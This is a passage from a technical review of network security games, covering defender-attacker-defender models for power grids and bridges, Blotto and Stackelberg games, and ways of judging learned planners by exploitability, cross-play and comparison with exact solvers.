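The last figure assumes that the infiltrator takes the route that would be best if nothing had changed and meets defences it doesn't know about, so it isn't the value of any game. Brown and colleagues expect infiltrators to learn about these defences eventually, and suggest that the defender may then need a zero-sum game with randomised strategies. They also warn that the absolute probabilities are of questionable value, but consider the comparison between scenarios plausible.

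An inspector in these models can appear on any edge. Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Layered Graph Security Games*, call this unrealistic because a patrol has to travel to the place where it intercepts someone. In their games, both sides choose whole routes through a graph. The paper shows that a linear program finds an equilibrium in polynomial time if the attacker is penalized each time the patrol catches it, like a driver who gets several speeding fines. If one capture ends the attack, finding an equilibrium is NP-hard.

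The attacker may also have to remember its earlier moves. Suppose a journey has two stages, each with an upper and a lower road, and the patrol chooses one side at random and stays there. An attacker who does the same gets caught half the time, but one who chooses at random again at the second stage gets caught three-quarters of the time, because changing sides guarantees an encounter with the patrol. A policy based only on the attacker's current position can't make the second choice depend on the first.

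### Defend, attack, operate

In the models so far, the defender either interdicts or uses the network. A power company does something different: it strengthens some lines, an attacker destroys others, and the company then reroutes electricity over what is left. Brown and colleagues write this three-stage problem as

min over w of max over x of min over y of the operating cost,

where w is the set of lines the defender protects, x is the set of lines the attacker hits, and y is the way the defender operates the damaged grid. The cost includes a penalty for customers left without power. The attacker is the interdictor here, and the defender moves both first and last.

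The second and third stages form an *attacker-defender model*, which is useful on its own for measuring how much damage the worst attack can do. In a study of the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, Brown and colleagues found that destroying two components, the storage sites, would stop all output. If the defender protected a "critical backbone" of pipelines and pumps, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven other components to cut output by more than half.

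A linear solver can't handle the last two stages directly, because an attack removes a line's capacity, which puts products of variables in the dual of the operator's problem. Brown and colleagues instead leave the capacity in place and add a penalty for using an attacked line, large enough that the operator never uses it. The attack then changes only the operator's objective, as in the shortest-path model, and the dual is linear. The penalty should be no larger than necessary, since a large one loosens the solver's bounds.

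Two stages are sometimes enough for the defender. *Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures* (Alderson, Brown and Carlyle, 2014) distinguishes attacker-defender models, which find vulnerabilities, from defender-attacker models, which plan defences without a third, operating stage. If an attacker will hit several subway stations and the damage at each doesn't depend on the others, the defender can simply guard the most valuable ones. A power grid needs the third stage because the damage from losing one line depends on which others still work.

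Brown and colleagues tested the three-stage model on a standard test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could destroy four lines and the defender could protect eight:

| Defence | Cost after the worst attack, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $915,023 |
| The four lines in the worst attack on the undefended grid, plus the best four others | $538,192 |
| The best eight lines | $421,028 |

The best plan for this grid protects only two of the four lines that the attacker would hit if there were no defence. The attacker then leaves the other two alone, because they are no longer part of the most damaging attack. Protecting all four costs almost 28% more than the best plan, even when the defender chooses the other four protected lines optimally. An analyst can't find the best plan by considering a single attack, however damaging, because the defence changes which attack is worst.

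### Seven bridges

The three-stage problem can't usually be converted into one mixed-integer program. Taking a dual worked for the shortest path because the inner problem had no integer variables, but here the attacker in the middle stage makes yes-or-no choices, which require them. Alderson and colleagues therefore use decomposition again. A master problem chooses the best defence against a list of known attacks, with a separate plan for operating the network after each one. A subproblem finds the most damaging attack on that defence and adds it to the list. This subproblem is an attacker-defender model, which is itself solved by decomposition.

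One demonstration of the method uses Euler's seven bridges of Königsberg, with 7,600 travellers and roads and bridges that slow down as more people use them. With every bridge intact, the average trip takes 37.6 minutes. The worst single loss is bridge c, which adds 9.2 minutes to the average trip. Losing d, the busiest bridge, is only the third worst. An attacker who destroys both c and d adds 44.5 minutes, while one who picks two bridges at random adds 18.9 on average. Risk assessments that treat attacks like random accidents would therefore greatly underestimate the damage.

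If the attacker can destroy two bridges, these are the best defences:

| Bridges protected | Which ones | Worst attack that remains | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | c and d | 82.1 minutes |
| 1 | c | a and b | 75.9 minutes |
| 2 | b and d | c and g | 65.3 minutes |
| 3 | b, c and d | a and f | 58.9 minutes |
| 4 | b, c, f and g | a and d | 55.0 minutes |

The best single bridge to protect, c, isn't in the best pair, so a city that protected c this year and another bridge next year couldn't end up with the best pair. Officials can also use the model to compare protecting bridges with building new ones. If they added one invulnerable bridge and protected one old bridge, the average trip after the worst attack would fall to 53.5 minutes, slightly less than if they protected four old bridges.

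The method found the best four bridges to protect by solving 12 attacker-defender problems, while checking every defence would have required solving 35. Checking them all would have been feasible in this small example, which uses invented traffic figures, but Alderson and colleagues designed the method for networks where it isn't. Both three-stage examples assume that protection makes a line or bridge invulnerable and that the defender knows how many attacks to expect. Brown and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for different attack budgets.

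### When moving first helps

In a zero-sum game, a leader who has to reveal a complete plan can't do better than in simultaneous play, and often does worse. In the earlier Blotto game with 100 units against 60, the stronger side would lose at least two of the seven nodes it otherwise wins on average. A leader who reveals only the equilibrium probabilities does as well as in simultaneous play.

Revealing probabilities can even help the defender when the two sides have different interests. In another example with one guard and two nodes, the attacker gains 2 from the richer node and 1 from the poorer one, while the defender loses 1 if the richer node falls and 3 if the poorer one does. If both sides move at the same time, the defender guards the richer node with probability 2/3 and the attacker hits it with probability 3/4, so each side makes the other indifferent between the nodes. The defender's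 expected loss is 3/4.

Now suppose the attacker can see the guard's odds. If the defender guards the richer node slightly less than 2/3 of the time, the attacker does best by attacking it every time. The defender's expected loss then falls to just over 1/3. Its strategy has hardly changed, but it gains because the attacker, knowing the odds, never attacks the node the defender most wants to protect.

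The same reasoning applies to any number of nodes, as long as the attacker hits only one and the defender can shift guards freely between them. The defender wants more protection at whichever node will be attacked. It can keep adding guards there until the attacker prefers another node, then protect that node as well, and continue until the guards run out. The best strategy to announce is therefore one that makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible, which is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker has been watching can use the same strategy either way. The best strategy to announce may differ from a Nash equilibrium strategy if the attacker can hit several nodes at once or if guards have to follow fixed patrols.

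Under the lottery rule, where a side's chance of winning a node equals its share of the units there, a leader can benefit even from revealing its complete allocation. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compares moving first with moving simultaneously. The order of play makes no difference if both sides agree on the relative values of the nodes. In the paper's example they disagree, because the leader values node 1 at 1 and node 2 at 5, while the follower, who has a budget of 1, values them at 1 and 0.5.

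| Leader's budget | Order of play | Leader's units on nodes 1 and 2 | Follower's units on nodes 1 and 2 | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Simultaneous | 0.025 and 0.475 | 0.340 and 0.660 | 2.161 | 1.223 |
| 0.5 | Leader first | 0.136 and 0.364 | 0.559 and 0.441 | 2.458 | 1.079 |
| 2 | Simultaneous | 0.667 and 1.333 | 0.833 and 0.167 | 4.889 | 0.611 |
| 2 | Leader first | 0.543 and 1.457 | 0.847 and 0.153 | 4.915 | 0.657 |

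With the smaller budget, the leader moves units to node 1, which it values less. The follower responds by sending more units there too, which leaves node 2 less contested. With the larger budget, the leader moves units away from node 1, leaving more of it to the follower, and both sides do better than in simultaneous play. At one budget between these two, the order of play makes no difference. Liu and colleagues prove that if the ratio of the leader's value to the follower's takes more than two different values across the nodes, the sequential and simultaneous equilibria never coincide.

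The leader has to predict which nodes the follower will contest to find the best allocation to reveal. The follower puts each unit where it adds most, until another unit would add the same amount at every node it contests. With n nodes, the follower could contest any of 2ⁿ − 1 sets. Liu and colleagues rank the nodes from lowest to highest by how much the leader values each one relative to how much the follower does. Against the leader's best allocation, the follower always contests the first k nodes in this ranking, for some k from 1 to n, so the leader only has to check n cases.

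A leader with a large budget gains little from moving first. In simultaneous play, it can always copy the follower's allocation in proportion, which guarantees it a share X/(X + Y) of everything it values, where X is its own budget and Y is the follower's. Moving first therefore can't multiply its payoff by more than (X + Y)/X. If the leader has twice the follower's budget, this limit is 1.5, and in the example above the actual gain is only 0.5%.

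A leader with a very small budget can gain far more, because it can use some of its units to draw the follower away from the node it wants. Suppose the leader has 0.1 units against the follower's 1 and cares almost entirely about node 1, while the follower values node 1 at 0.001 and node 2 at 1. In simultaneous play, the leader puts nearly everything on node 1. The follower needs very little of its budget to win node 2, so it sends the rest to node 1, where the leader wins with a probability of about 0.09. If the leader moves first, it can put 0.05 on each node. The follower then earns more by defending node 2 than by contesting node 1, so it spends its whole budget on node 2 and the leader wins node 1 for certain. This only works if the leader can't take its units back from node 2 before the contest begins.

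## How can one planner be shown to be better than another?

Papers on learned planners report a win rate against a fixed opponent, results against other trained policies, the gap to a known optimum, exploitability, or computing time. A planner can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Win rates depend on the opponent

The simplest test is to play many games against one opponent, but the result can depend heavily on which opponent is chosen. In *GraphChase*, Zhuang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated police officers, the defenders, trying to catch a fugitive on a road map of Mumbai before he reached an exit. One heuristic defence sent each officer toward a nearby threatened exit. It won all 1,000 simulations against a fugitive who took the shortest path to an exit, and all 1,000 against one who switched exits when officers came close. But it caught a fugitive trained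 with PPO only 2.9% of the time, a weakness that tests against the two simpler fugitives would have missed. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that tests against fixed or heuristic opponents can give high scores to brittle agents, which exploit one opponent's quirks and are themselves easy to exploit.

A program's win rate can also rise during training because it learns to exploit the particular opponent it is tested against. Yu (2026), in *PokaiTrainer*, trained a program to play competitive Pokémon, a game in which both players choose their moves at the same time, as in Blotto. Its win rate against a fixed older program became inflated in this way, so Yu relied on a different reference opponent, a version from partway through the same training run. Even a comparison between versions may not carry over to other opponents.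 A version that searched for longer before each move beat the standard version in 59.6% of games, but against people on a public ladder it won 56.0% of its games and the standard version won 53.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The number of games matters too. Yu gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for 256 games and 3 points for 1,024, so a 54% win rate over 256 games doesn't show that a planner is better than its opponent.

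### A balanced pool can still be unsafe

In *cross-play*, researchers play every trained attacker against every trained defender. Zhuang and colleagues did this on a simpler map of Mumbai, where every road takes equally long to cross. They used policies trained with PPO and with a version of PSRO that starts from pretrained policies. The table shows how often each defender caught each attacker:

| | PSRO defender | PPO defender |
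|---|---|---|
| PSRO attacker | 97.9% | 55.7% |
| PPO attacker | 94.0% | 73.7% |

The PSRO defender did better than the PPO defender against both attackers. Neither attacker did better against both defenders, because the PPO attacker escaped the PSRO defender more often than the PSRO attacker did but escaped the PPO defender less often.

Cross-play also misses any weakness that nobody in the pool knows how to exploit. Suppose each side has six units to spread over three nodes, and whoever takes more nodes wins. A draw counts as half a win. Then:

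- (3,3,0) beats (2,2,2) by taking the first two nodes.
- (2,2,2) beats (4,1,1) by taking the last two.
- (4,1,1) beats (3,3,0) by taking the first and the last.

A planner that picks one of these three allocations at random, with equal probability, scores 50% against each of them and against itself, so it has no weakness within this pool. But (0,4,2) beats both (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) by taking the last two nodes, and draws with (2,2,2), so it scores (1 + 1 + ½)/3, or 83%, against the planner. No allocation does better, because none beats all three. The game is symmetric, so its value is 50%, and the planner's exploitability is 33 percentage points.

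In a symmetric game, every strategy scores 50% on average against a copy of itself, including one that plays (2,2,2) every time. The 50% score in self-play is therefore not evidence of an equilibrium.

This game has a simple equilibrium strategy, which is to place 0, 2 and 4 units on the three nodes in random order. Each unit that an opponent adds to a node, up to the fifth, adds exactly 1/3 to its chance of winning that node minus its chance of losing it, and a sixth unit adds nothing. The opponent therefore averages a lead of zero nodes however it spreads its six units, unless it puts them all on one node, in which case it does worse. With equal budgets on three nodes, neither player can win by more than one node, so an average lead of zero means a score of 50%.

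Here is how four planners do on three different tests:

| Planner | Score against (3,3,0) | Average score against the pool | Worst score against any allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (4,1,1) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always (0,4,2) | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Equal mixture of the pool | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 0, 2 and 4 in random order | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who tested only against the pool would choose (0,4,2), which always loses to (1,5,0). The equilibrium strategy and the equal mixture differ only in the last column.

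People's allocations can give the same false impression. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) draws on Blotto games in which people on Facebook divided 100 units among five nodes. Of three allocations it compares, (37,37,21,3,2) beats both of the others. It would still lose four of the five nodes to (0,38,30,16,16), so beating the other two does not make it the best choice.

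*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), which uses Blotto as a test case, proves that a broad class of zero-sum games splits into a transitive component, in which better players beat worse ones, and a cyclic component, as in rock-paper-scissors. When the cyclic component is large, there may be no best player.

Yu compared two Pokémon programs that shared the same neural network. One approximated an equilibrium before each move, and the other used an ordinary tree search. The tree-search program won 51.7% of 2,048 games between them, so the two looked equally good. Yu then tested each program against an opponent that knew the program's strategy and the true state of the game and searched for the best reply. This opponent won 83.6% of the time against the tree search and 49.6% against the equilibrium program. The second result doesn't prove that the program plays an equilibrium,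 since this kind of opponent looks only a short way ahead, but the gap is strong evidence that the equilibrium program is harder to exploit.

### Computing exploitability exactly

To calculate exploitability, a researcher needs the best response to the planner. This is easy to find in one-shot Blotto, even with 100 units and ten nodes. The researcher runs the planner many times to estimate how often it places each amount on each node, then uses the dynamic programming described earlier to find the best response to those frequencies. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) uses a small version of Blotto as a test game partly because it requires mixed strategies but is still simple enough for a computer to calculate exact distances to equilibrium.

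Games with many steps take more work. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the procedure for a neural network. A program records the network's action probabilities at every *information state*, meaning every situation a player can tell apart from the others. It then works through the full game tree to find each player's best response. The result is exact for that network, but the program has to cover even situations the planner would almost never reach.

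Until recently, researchers mostly did this calculation exactly only for tiny games and used head-to-head results for larger ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* extends exact calculation to five games with between 6 million and 27 million information states. Its program uses a compact representation instead of the full game tree, so each evaluation takes only about 30 to 90 seconds.

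The paper then compares seven learning methods over 7,000 training runs. PPO and two similar methods, trained in plain self-play, matched or beat four methods built for such games, including PSRO and a neural version of fictitious play. Researchers had generally assumed that the more elaborate methods were needed because plain self-play can cycle forever. The result may be partly because the experiments started from settings that reward random play more than usual. The evidence is also limited because four of the five games are variants of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves, the comparison includes only the original version of PSRO, and every run stopped after 10 million steps. None of the five is a resource allocation game. Still, a planner trained with PPO isn't necessarily more exploitable than one trained with PSRO, so both have to be tested to find out which is safer.

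### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

Most games of practical interest are too large for an exact calculation. No-limit Texas hold'em has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Games on networks also become too large quickly. On a 30-by-30 grid, the programs that Zhuang and colleagues tested were still listing the fugitive's possible routes after two days. One alternative is to sample some of the opponent's plans, but this can make a defence look safer than it is if the sample misses the most damaging ones.

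Another way to test a planner is to train an opponent against it. Once the planner's policy is fixed, the opponent faces a single-player problem, and reinforcement learning can search for a good solution. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) combined this training with tree search. The trained opponent's true average payoff can't exceed that of the best response, so it gives a lower bound on the planner's exploitability.

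The bound can be close to the true figure or well below it. In two small games, neural-network opponents found 86% to 97% of the true figure. In a much larger poker game, against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found 69%, while a hand-designed poker search found 99%. Against a player who chooses at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the hand-designed search 65%. Since different searches miss different weaknesses, it makes sense to run several and keep the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this with three opponents, each produced by a different method.

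Testing a planner against existing opponents takes less work than training new ones, but it reveals less of the planner's exploitability. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tested 43 programs, most of them competition entries. On average, the strongest opponent for each program among the 43 revealed about 75% of the exploitability that specially trained opponents did.

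Luck can also make measured results too high. Uniformly random play can't be exploited in rock-paper-scissors, but Lanctot and colleagues measured its exploitability as 9.31 points per 1,000 rounds, partly because they took the highest of many noisy scores. Playing new games against the opponent that produced the highest score removes that source of error.

Failing to find an opponent that beats a planner is weak evidence that none exists. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that could beat an early version of a program, but not later ones. They suspect that the opponent never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, their trained opponent beat a program that had won every game against two established programs. The opponent steered the program into positions where it misjudged the final score, and won however much search the program used.

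A fall in a trained opponent's winnings doesn't prove that a planner has become harder to exploit. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports that opponents trained against a program for three-player Liar's Poker won about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against more advanced versions. The program probably did become harder to exploit, but the opponents were small networks, and a stronger one might have won more.

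### What equilibrium play gives up

As in the two-node game, equilibrium play gives up gains against a predictable opponent. The equilibrium strategy above scores only 50% against an attacker who always plays (3,3,0), whereas always playing (4,1,1) would win every game. If real attackers are predictable, a high win rate against them is valuable in itself.

Equilibrium play can earn much less than play that exploits opponents' weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is random play, which earns nothing on average against the 43 programs that Lanctot and colleagues tested. The best program earned 288 points per 1,000 rounds, and none of the others could beat it by more than about 4. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, Timbers and colleagues found that a near-equilibrium program won only 30% of what it could have won from a weak opponent.

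Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to study its opponent's earlier hands. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand against a set of flawed opponents, compared with 0.5 for a program trained only in self-play. They also point out that averaging winnings over opponents can hide progress. Even a best response wins little against some opponents, so a program can get much better at exploiting them while its average barely moves. Dividing the program's winnings against each opponent by what a best response would win makes this progress visible.

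The danger is that the planner may be wrong about its opponent. A best response to a mistaken model can itself be highly exploitable, as *StratFormer* (2026) notes. Li and Huang control this risk by checking each new strategy before playing it. Their program counts the opponent's actions and models only those departures from equilibrium that are statistically clear. It then computes a response to an opponent who partly follows the model and partly plays freely. Finally, it calculates the exact exploitability of that response and plays it only if the figure is within a set limit, here 0.15 chips per hand. These are the results against 24 flawed opponents in Leduc:

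| Strategy | Average gain over equilibrium play, in chips per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to each opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the learned model, used half the time | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Li and Huang's method | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The method gained almost as much as the riskier use of the same model, with less than a tenth of the exploitability. It still captured under a fifth of the available gain, because 800 hands were often too few to confirm how an opponent was playing. It also depends on an exact best response, which took about 3 milliseconds to compute in Leduc but is infeasible in most large network games. In those games, a planner could only be tested against a trained opponent, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

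### Comparing a planner with an exact solver

When one side reveals its plan, as in interdiction, the objective includes the opponent's best response. A planner's gap to the exact optimum therefore measures how far it falls short against the strongest possible opponent on the networks tested. When both sides move at once, the value of the game is the benchmark for a planner's worst-case payoff.

Without such a benchmark, a raw score can mislead. In the earlier chain of three pumping stations, a defender with the same budget as the attacker can't guarantee a survival rate above 1/6 (about 16.7%), so a planner that guarantees 16% is almost optimal, even though 16% looks poor. If a solver runs out of time before finding the optimum, it usually still provides a bound on it, and the planner's gap to the optimum is no larger than its gap to that bound.

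Learned planners are often faster, but comparing computing times means little unless the plans are equally good. A fair test gives a solver the same time as the planner and compares the best plan each has found by then. Training time should also be included. If a solver takes a minute per network and a trained planner takes a second, ten hours of training save time only after about 610 networks.

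The payoff-sampling experiments by Lanier and colleagues show why planners have to be compared on the quality of their solutions before the number of episodes they simulate. In a synthetic game with small equilibria, their method reached an exploitability of 0.024 with 256 simulated episodes, while simulating every pairing took 784 episodes and reached 0.036. The difference in exploitability wasn't statistically significant, so the method did about equally well with a third of the episodes. In the Blotto game described earlier, the same reduction in episodes almost doubled the exploitability.

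## How does a learned planner move resources across a network, and what has it beaten?

An and Zhou's planners and a system called HGFormer, both from 2025, allocate resources on a network step by step. In An and Zhou's work, the players start with units already on the network and move them along its edges. HGFormer first places an attacker's units and then moves them.

### Blotto over many steps

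In An and Zhou's game, each step is a Blotto contest with its own reward, and the units start each step where they ended the previous one. The planner therefore has to weigh winning the current contest against positioning its units well for the next.

With five nodes and eight units per side, each player has 495 possible allocations, so the game has 495² = 245,025 positions, a small number for a computer. The actions are harder to handle because most of the 390,625 ways to give every unit a destination are illegal. For example, on a ring where a unit can stay or step to either neighbour, each unit can move to three of the five nodes, counting its own. That leaves 3⁸ = 6,561 legal actions, or 1.7% of the total, and the legal set changes whenever a unit moves.

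### Keeping moves legal

An and Zhou's planners use a *mask*, a matrix of ones and zeros that marks which moves are legal and changes at every step. It describes a move by how many places along the list of nodes it takes a unit, counting on from the last node to the first. Suppose four nodes lie in a line, with two-way edges between neighbours. A player has one unit on node 1, one on node 2 and two on node 4. The mask is:

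| Unit | Stay | One place on | Two places on | Three places on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On node 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On node 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First unit on node 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second unit on node 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Counting three places on from node 4 wraps around to node 3, so the units on node 4 can either stay or move back there. The mask leaves 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 legal actions out of 256.

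Under An and Zhou's formula, the matrix in their four-node example should also end with two rows of (1, 0, 0, 1). The printed matrix has different entries there, so the sample action they present as valid is illegal.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) explains how a mask keeps a policy network from choosing illegal actions. The network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In the paper's example, four actions all have a score of 1, so each has a probability of 25%. If the third action is illegal, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000. Its probability falls to practically zero, and the other three rise to 33% each.

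The mask also changes what the network learns. If the first action turns out well, the update raises its score and lowers the scores of the other two legal actions, but leaves the illegal action's score unchanged. Huang and Ontañón prove that this is still a correct update for the masked policy.

The usual alternative is to let the planner try illegal moves and penalise it for them. Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods by training PPO on a simple strategy game in which a worker collects resources and takes them back to a base. These are the average scores over four training runs:

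| Map | Best result with a penalty | With a mask | Trained with a mask, tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 17.4 |

Penalties failed on the larger maps because the planner rarely found a legal move to learn from. Usually only two units could act, so a randomly chosen square contained one of them 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.3% of the time on the largest. The last column shows that a planner trained with a mask still needs it after training. The experiment is evidence that masks make learning possible, but it doesn't test whether they make a planner hard to beat, because no enemy interferes in this task.

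Masks are still in use, as in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026), which trains a graph neural network with a masked version of PPO for a team game on a graph.

### Training with DQN and PPO

Let Q(s, a) stand for a DQN's estimate of the total reward after action a in state s. After a move, the program knows the reward r and the next state s′, and shifts its estimate toward

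r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the legal actions a′ in the next state. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. If a move earns 1, the best estimate in the next state is 3, and γ is 0.9, the new target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. The mask matters here too. If the maximum included illegal actions, the target could depend on a large estimate for a move that nobody can make.

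PPO calculates each action's *advantage*, which is its result minus the result expected in that state. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the action more likely, but only up to a limit, which keeps one lucky game from changing the policy too much. With a common setting of 0.2, raising such an action's probability from 0.30 improves the training objective only until the probability reaches 0.36, which is 1.2 times as high.

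Both algorithms come from problems with a single decision-maker and treat the opponent as part of the environment, so a high estimate means that a move did well against the opponents the planner faced in training. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, criticised this approach for assuming that the other agent's behaviour is fixed. His alternative resembles Q-learning, the method behind DQN, but replaces the maximum over actions with the value of a small zero-sum game in each state, so that the planner prepares for the opponent's best reply instead of its usual one.

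### What An and Zhou's planners beat

An and Zhou's DQN won between 64% and 80% of its games against an opponent that moves at random. This shows that it learned something useful, but a random opponent is weak, and these figures don't show how much better a planner could have done. The highest possible win rate is below 100%, because random moves are sometimes good by luck.

This game is small enough that a computer could find the best possible score with dynamic programming, by working backwards through the 245,025 positions from the last step to the first. A planner that won 80% would be excellent if the best possible score were 82%, but would fall well short if it were 99%.

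The most impressive result is a 100% win rate against a "greedy" opponent. This opponent is a network from an earlier round of training that always takes the action with the highest estimate, not a rule of thumb that grabs the most valuable node. Because the opponent never varies its moves and every game began from the same position, one memorised sequence of moves can beat it.

The planner's other results suggest that this is roughly what happened. Its win rate fell to about 50% against an opponent that moved at random. Random moves quickly lead to positions that don't come up against the greedy opponent, and the planner had learned little about them.

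When two learners trained against each other, each won about half of the games, which isn't evidence that either played well, so their games against random play are a better test. An and Zhou write that a DQN trained against another learner won 62% of its games against random play, but the win rates in their tables range from 39% to 56%. At the lower end of that range, the DQN did worse than random moves would have.

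An and Zhou's earlier double-oracle method computes an equilibrium for a single-step game. The last step of the longer game is a game of this kind, so the method provides an exact benchmark for that step, but they didn't use it to test the learned planners.

### What the difference between two sides leaves out

By recording only the difference between the two players' units at each node, An and Zhou's state halves the size of the input but loses information. Suppose each side has two units on three nodes in a line:

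| | Red's units | Blue's units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Second position | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 |

If Blue stays put in the first position, Red can move its unit from node 2 to node 3 and hold two nodes to Blue's one. In the second position, Red has no unit close enough to reach node 3, and none of its moves puts it ahead. The mask rules out different moves in the two positions, but the network receives the same input for both, so it produces the same estimates, which are at best a compromise between the two positions.

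With five nodes and eight units a side, the 245,025 positions produce only 15,421 different inputs, so each input stands for about 16 positions on average. The worst case is when the two players have the same number of units at every node. The network receives all zeros for all 495 of these positions, whether both players have every unit on node 1 or both have spread their units across the graph.

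A simple fix would be to give the planner ten numbers instead of five, one for each side at each node. Retraining it with both allocations would also show how many games it loses because it lacks this information.

### Predictable play

A trained DQN normally plays a pure strategy, so an opponent who knows its policy can prepare for every move. Littman demonstrated his algorithm on a simple two-player game in which the best policy has to randomise.

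An and Zhou's 100% result shows how vulnerable a deterministic player can be. The beaten opponent was itself a trained network, and it lost every game from that starting position to a DQN trained specifically against it. The new DQN is also deterministic, so there is no reason to expect it to be safer.

In *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), people defend a six-node graph against a DQN attacker. In each round, the attacker targets one node and the defender protects one, and the attack succeeds only if they choose different nodes. Predictability is therefore dangerous for the attacker, because a defender who could predict its target would never lose a node.

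PPO can learn a randomised policy, but randomising has no advantage when training against a fixed opponent, because some deterministic policy is always a best response. Learning useful randomness requires an opponent that adapts or an extra reward for varied play.

Randomising isn't enough if training never covers what a real opponent might do. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) tests learned policies in a war game where two sides take turns shooting or moving units to adjacent spaces. The Q-value should be a payoff that a side can guarantee against any opponent. Against 16 heuristic opponents, the blue policy always got at least that much, but the red policy sometimes got less. The researchers then directed more of the training toward these heuristics, which is sensible but doesn't cover opponents outside that set.

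### HGFormer's game

*HGFormer* (Lv and Lei, 2025) studies a game that adds an opening stage. The defender, Blue, spreads its units over a graph, and the attacker, Red, places its own after seeing Blue's layout. The side with more units at a node takes it, and Red wins ties. The winner keeps all its units there, while the loser's disappear. Both sides then move units along edges for several rounds. Each side's final score is the total value of the nodes it holds, minus a penalty for its moves.

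Red starts with half as many units as Blue but can draw level before the first round of movement. Suppose there are 70 nodes, with 350 units for Blue and 175 for Red. Red can match Blue exactly at a set of nodes where Blue has 175 units in total. Because Red wins ties, it keeps all its units and destroys those 175, leaving both sides with 175. Lv and Lei's algorithm also lets Red see Blue's move in each round before choosing its own, although they describe the game as one in which both sides move simultaneously.

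### Placing units one node at a time

The input to HGFormer's placement policy describes each node by its value, its number of edges and the number of units each side has there. Unlike An and Zhou's state, this keeps the two sides' units separate. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then turns each node's description into a weighted average over all the nodes, with weights that depend partly on how many edges apart two nodes are. An extra "virtual" node, linked to every real one, gathers a summary of the whole graph.

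The policy then places Red's units in a loop:

1. It combines the summary of the graph, the node it chose last and the remaining budget.
2. It uses this combination to score every node, and a mask rules out the nodes it has already chosen.
3. It picks a node from the resulting probabilities and commits just enough units to beat Blue there.
4. It subtracts those units from the budget and starts again.

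The network therefore only chooses which nodes to take, because Blue's layout fixes how many units Red must send to each one. This is the *knapsack problem*, in which someone fills a bag of limited size with the most valuable set of items. If node i is worth v_i and Blue has b_i units there, Red chooses a set of nodes with the largest total value whose b_i add up to no more than its budget.

Taking the node with the most value per unit doesn't always give the highest total, so a good placement policy has to learn when to skip that node. Suppose Red has 8 units. Node A is worth 0.7 and requires 3 units, while nodes B and C are each worth 0.8 and require 4. The greedy heuristic takes A first, which leaves enough units for only one of the others, for a total of 1.5. Skipping A and taking B and C gives the best total, 1.6.

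Lv and Lei compared their policy with this heuristic, with simulated annealing (a search that makes random changes and keeps most of the good ones) and with a mixed-integer program. Each figure is an average over 100 random graphs:

| Nodes | Greedy heuristic | Simulated annealing | Mixed-integer program | HGFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.1 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 38.6 |
| 30 | 104.4 | 114.8 | 124.8 | 123.0 |
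| 50 | 176.5 | 183.3 | 209.0 | 206.3 |
| 70 | 247.6 | 254.2 | 293.9 | 289.2 |

On 70 nodes, HGFormer scored 98% as much as the solver and 17% more than the heuristic. It took 3 milliseconds, while the solver took more than 50 seconds. Its largest gap from the solver, about 4.5%, was on the smallest graphs, where simulated annealing also beat it, although Lv and Lei write that it matched the solver on small graphs.

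The timing comparison is not very convincing because the baselines seem too slow. Ten nodes have only 1,024 possible subsets, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second, yet the solver reportedly takes more than 20 seconds. The greedy heuristic reportedly takes 0.2 seconds on 70 nodes, although sorting 70 numbers takes far less than a millisecond. Specialised algorithms usually solve knapsack problems of this size easily, so a fair test would use one.

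HGFormer did much worse when it divided the whole budget in a single step instead of choosing nodes one at a time. The single-step version scored 189 on 70 nodes, well below the greedy heuristic. Under winner-takes-all, a side that sends slightly too little to a node gets nothing, and anything above the required amount is wasted. The step-by-step version never makes either mistake because a rule sets the right amount for each node it chooses, so part of its advantage comes from this rule and not from better planning.

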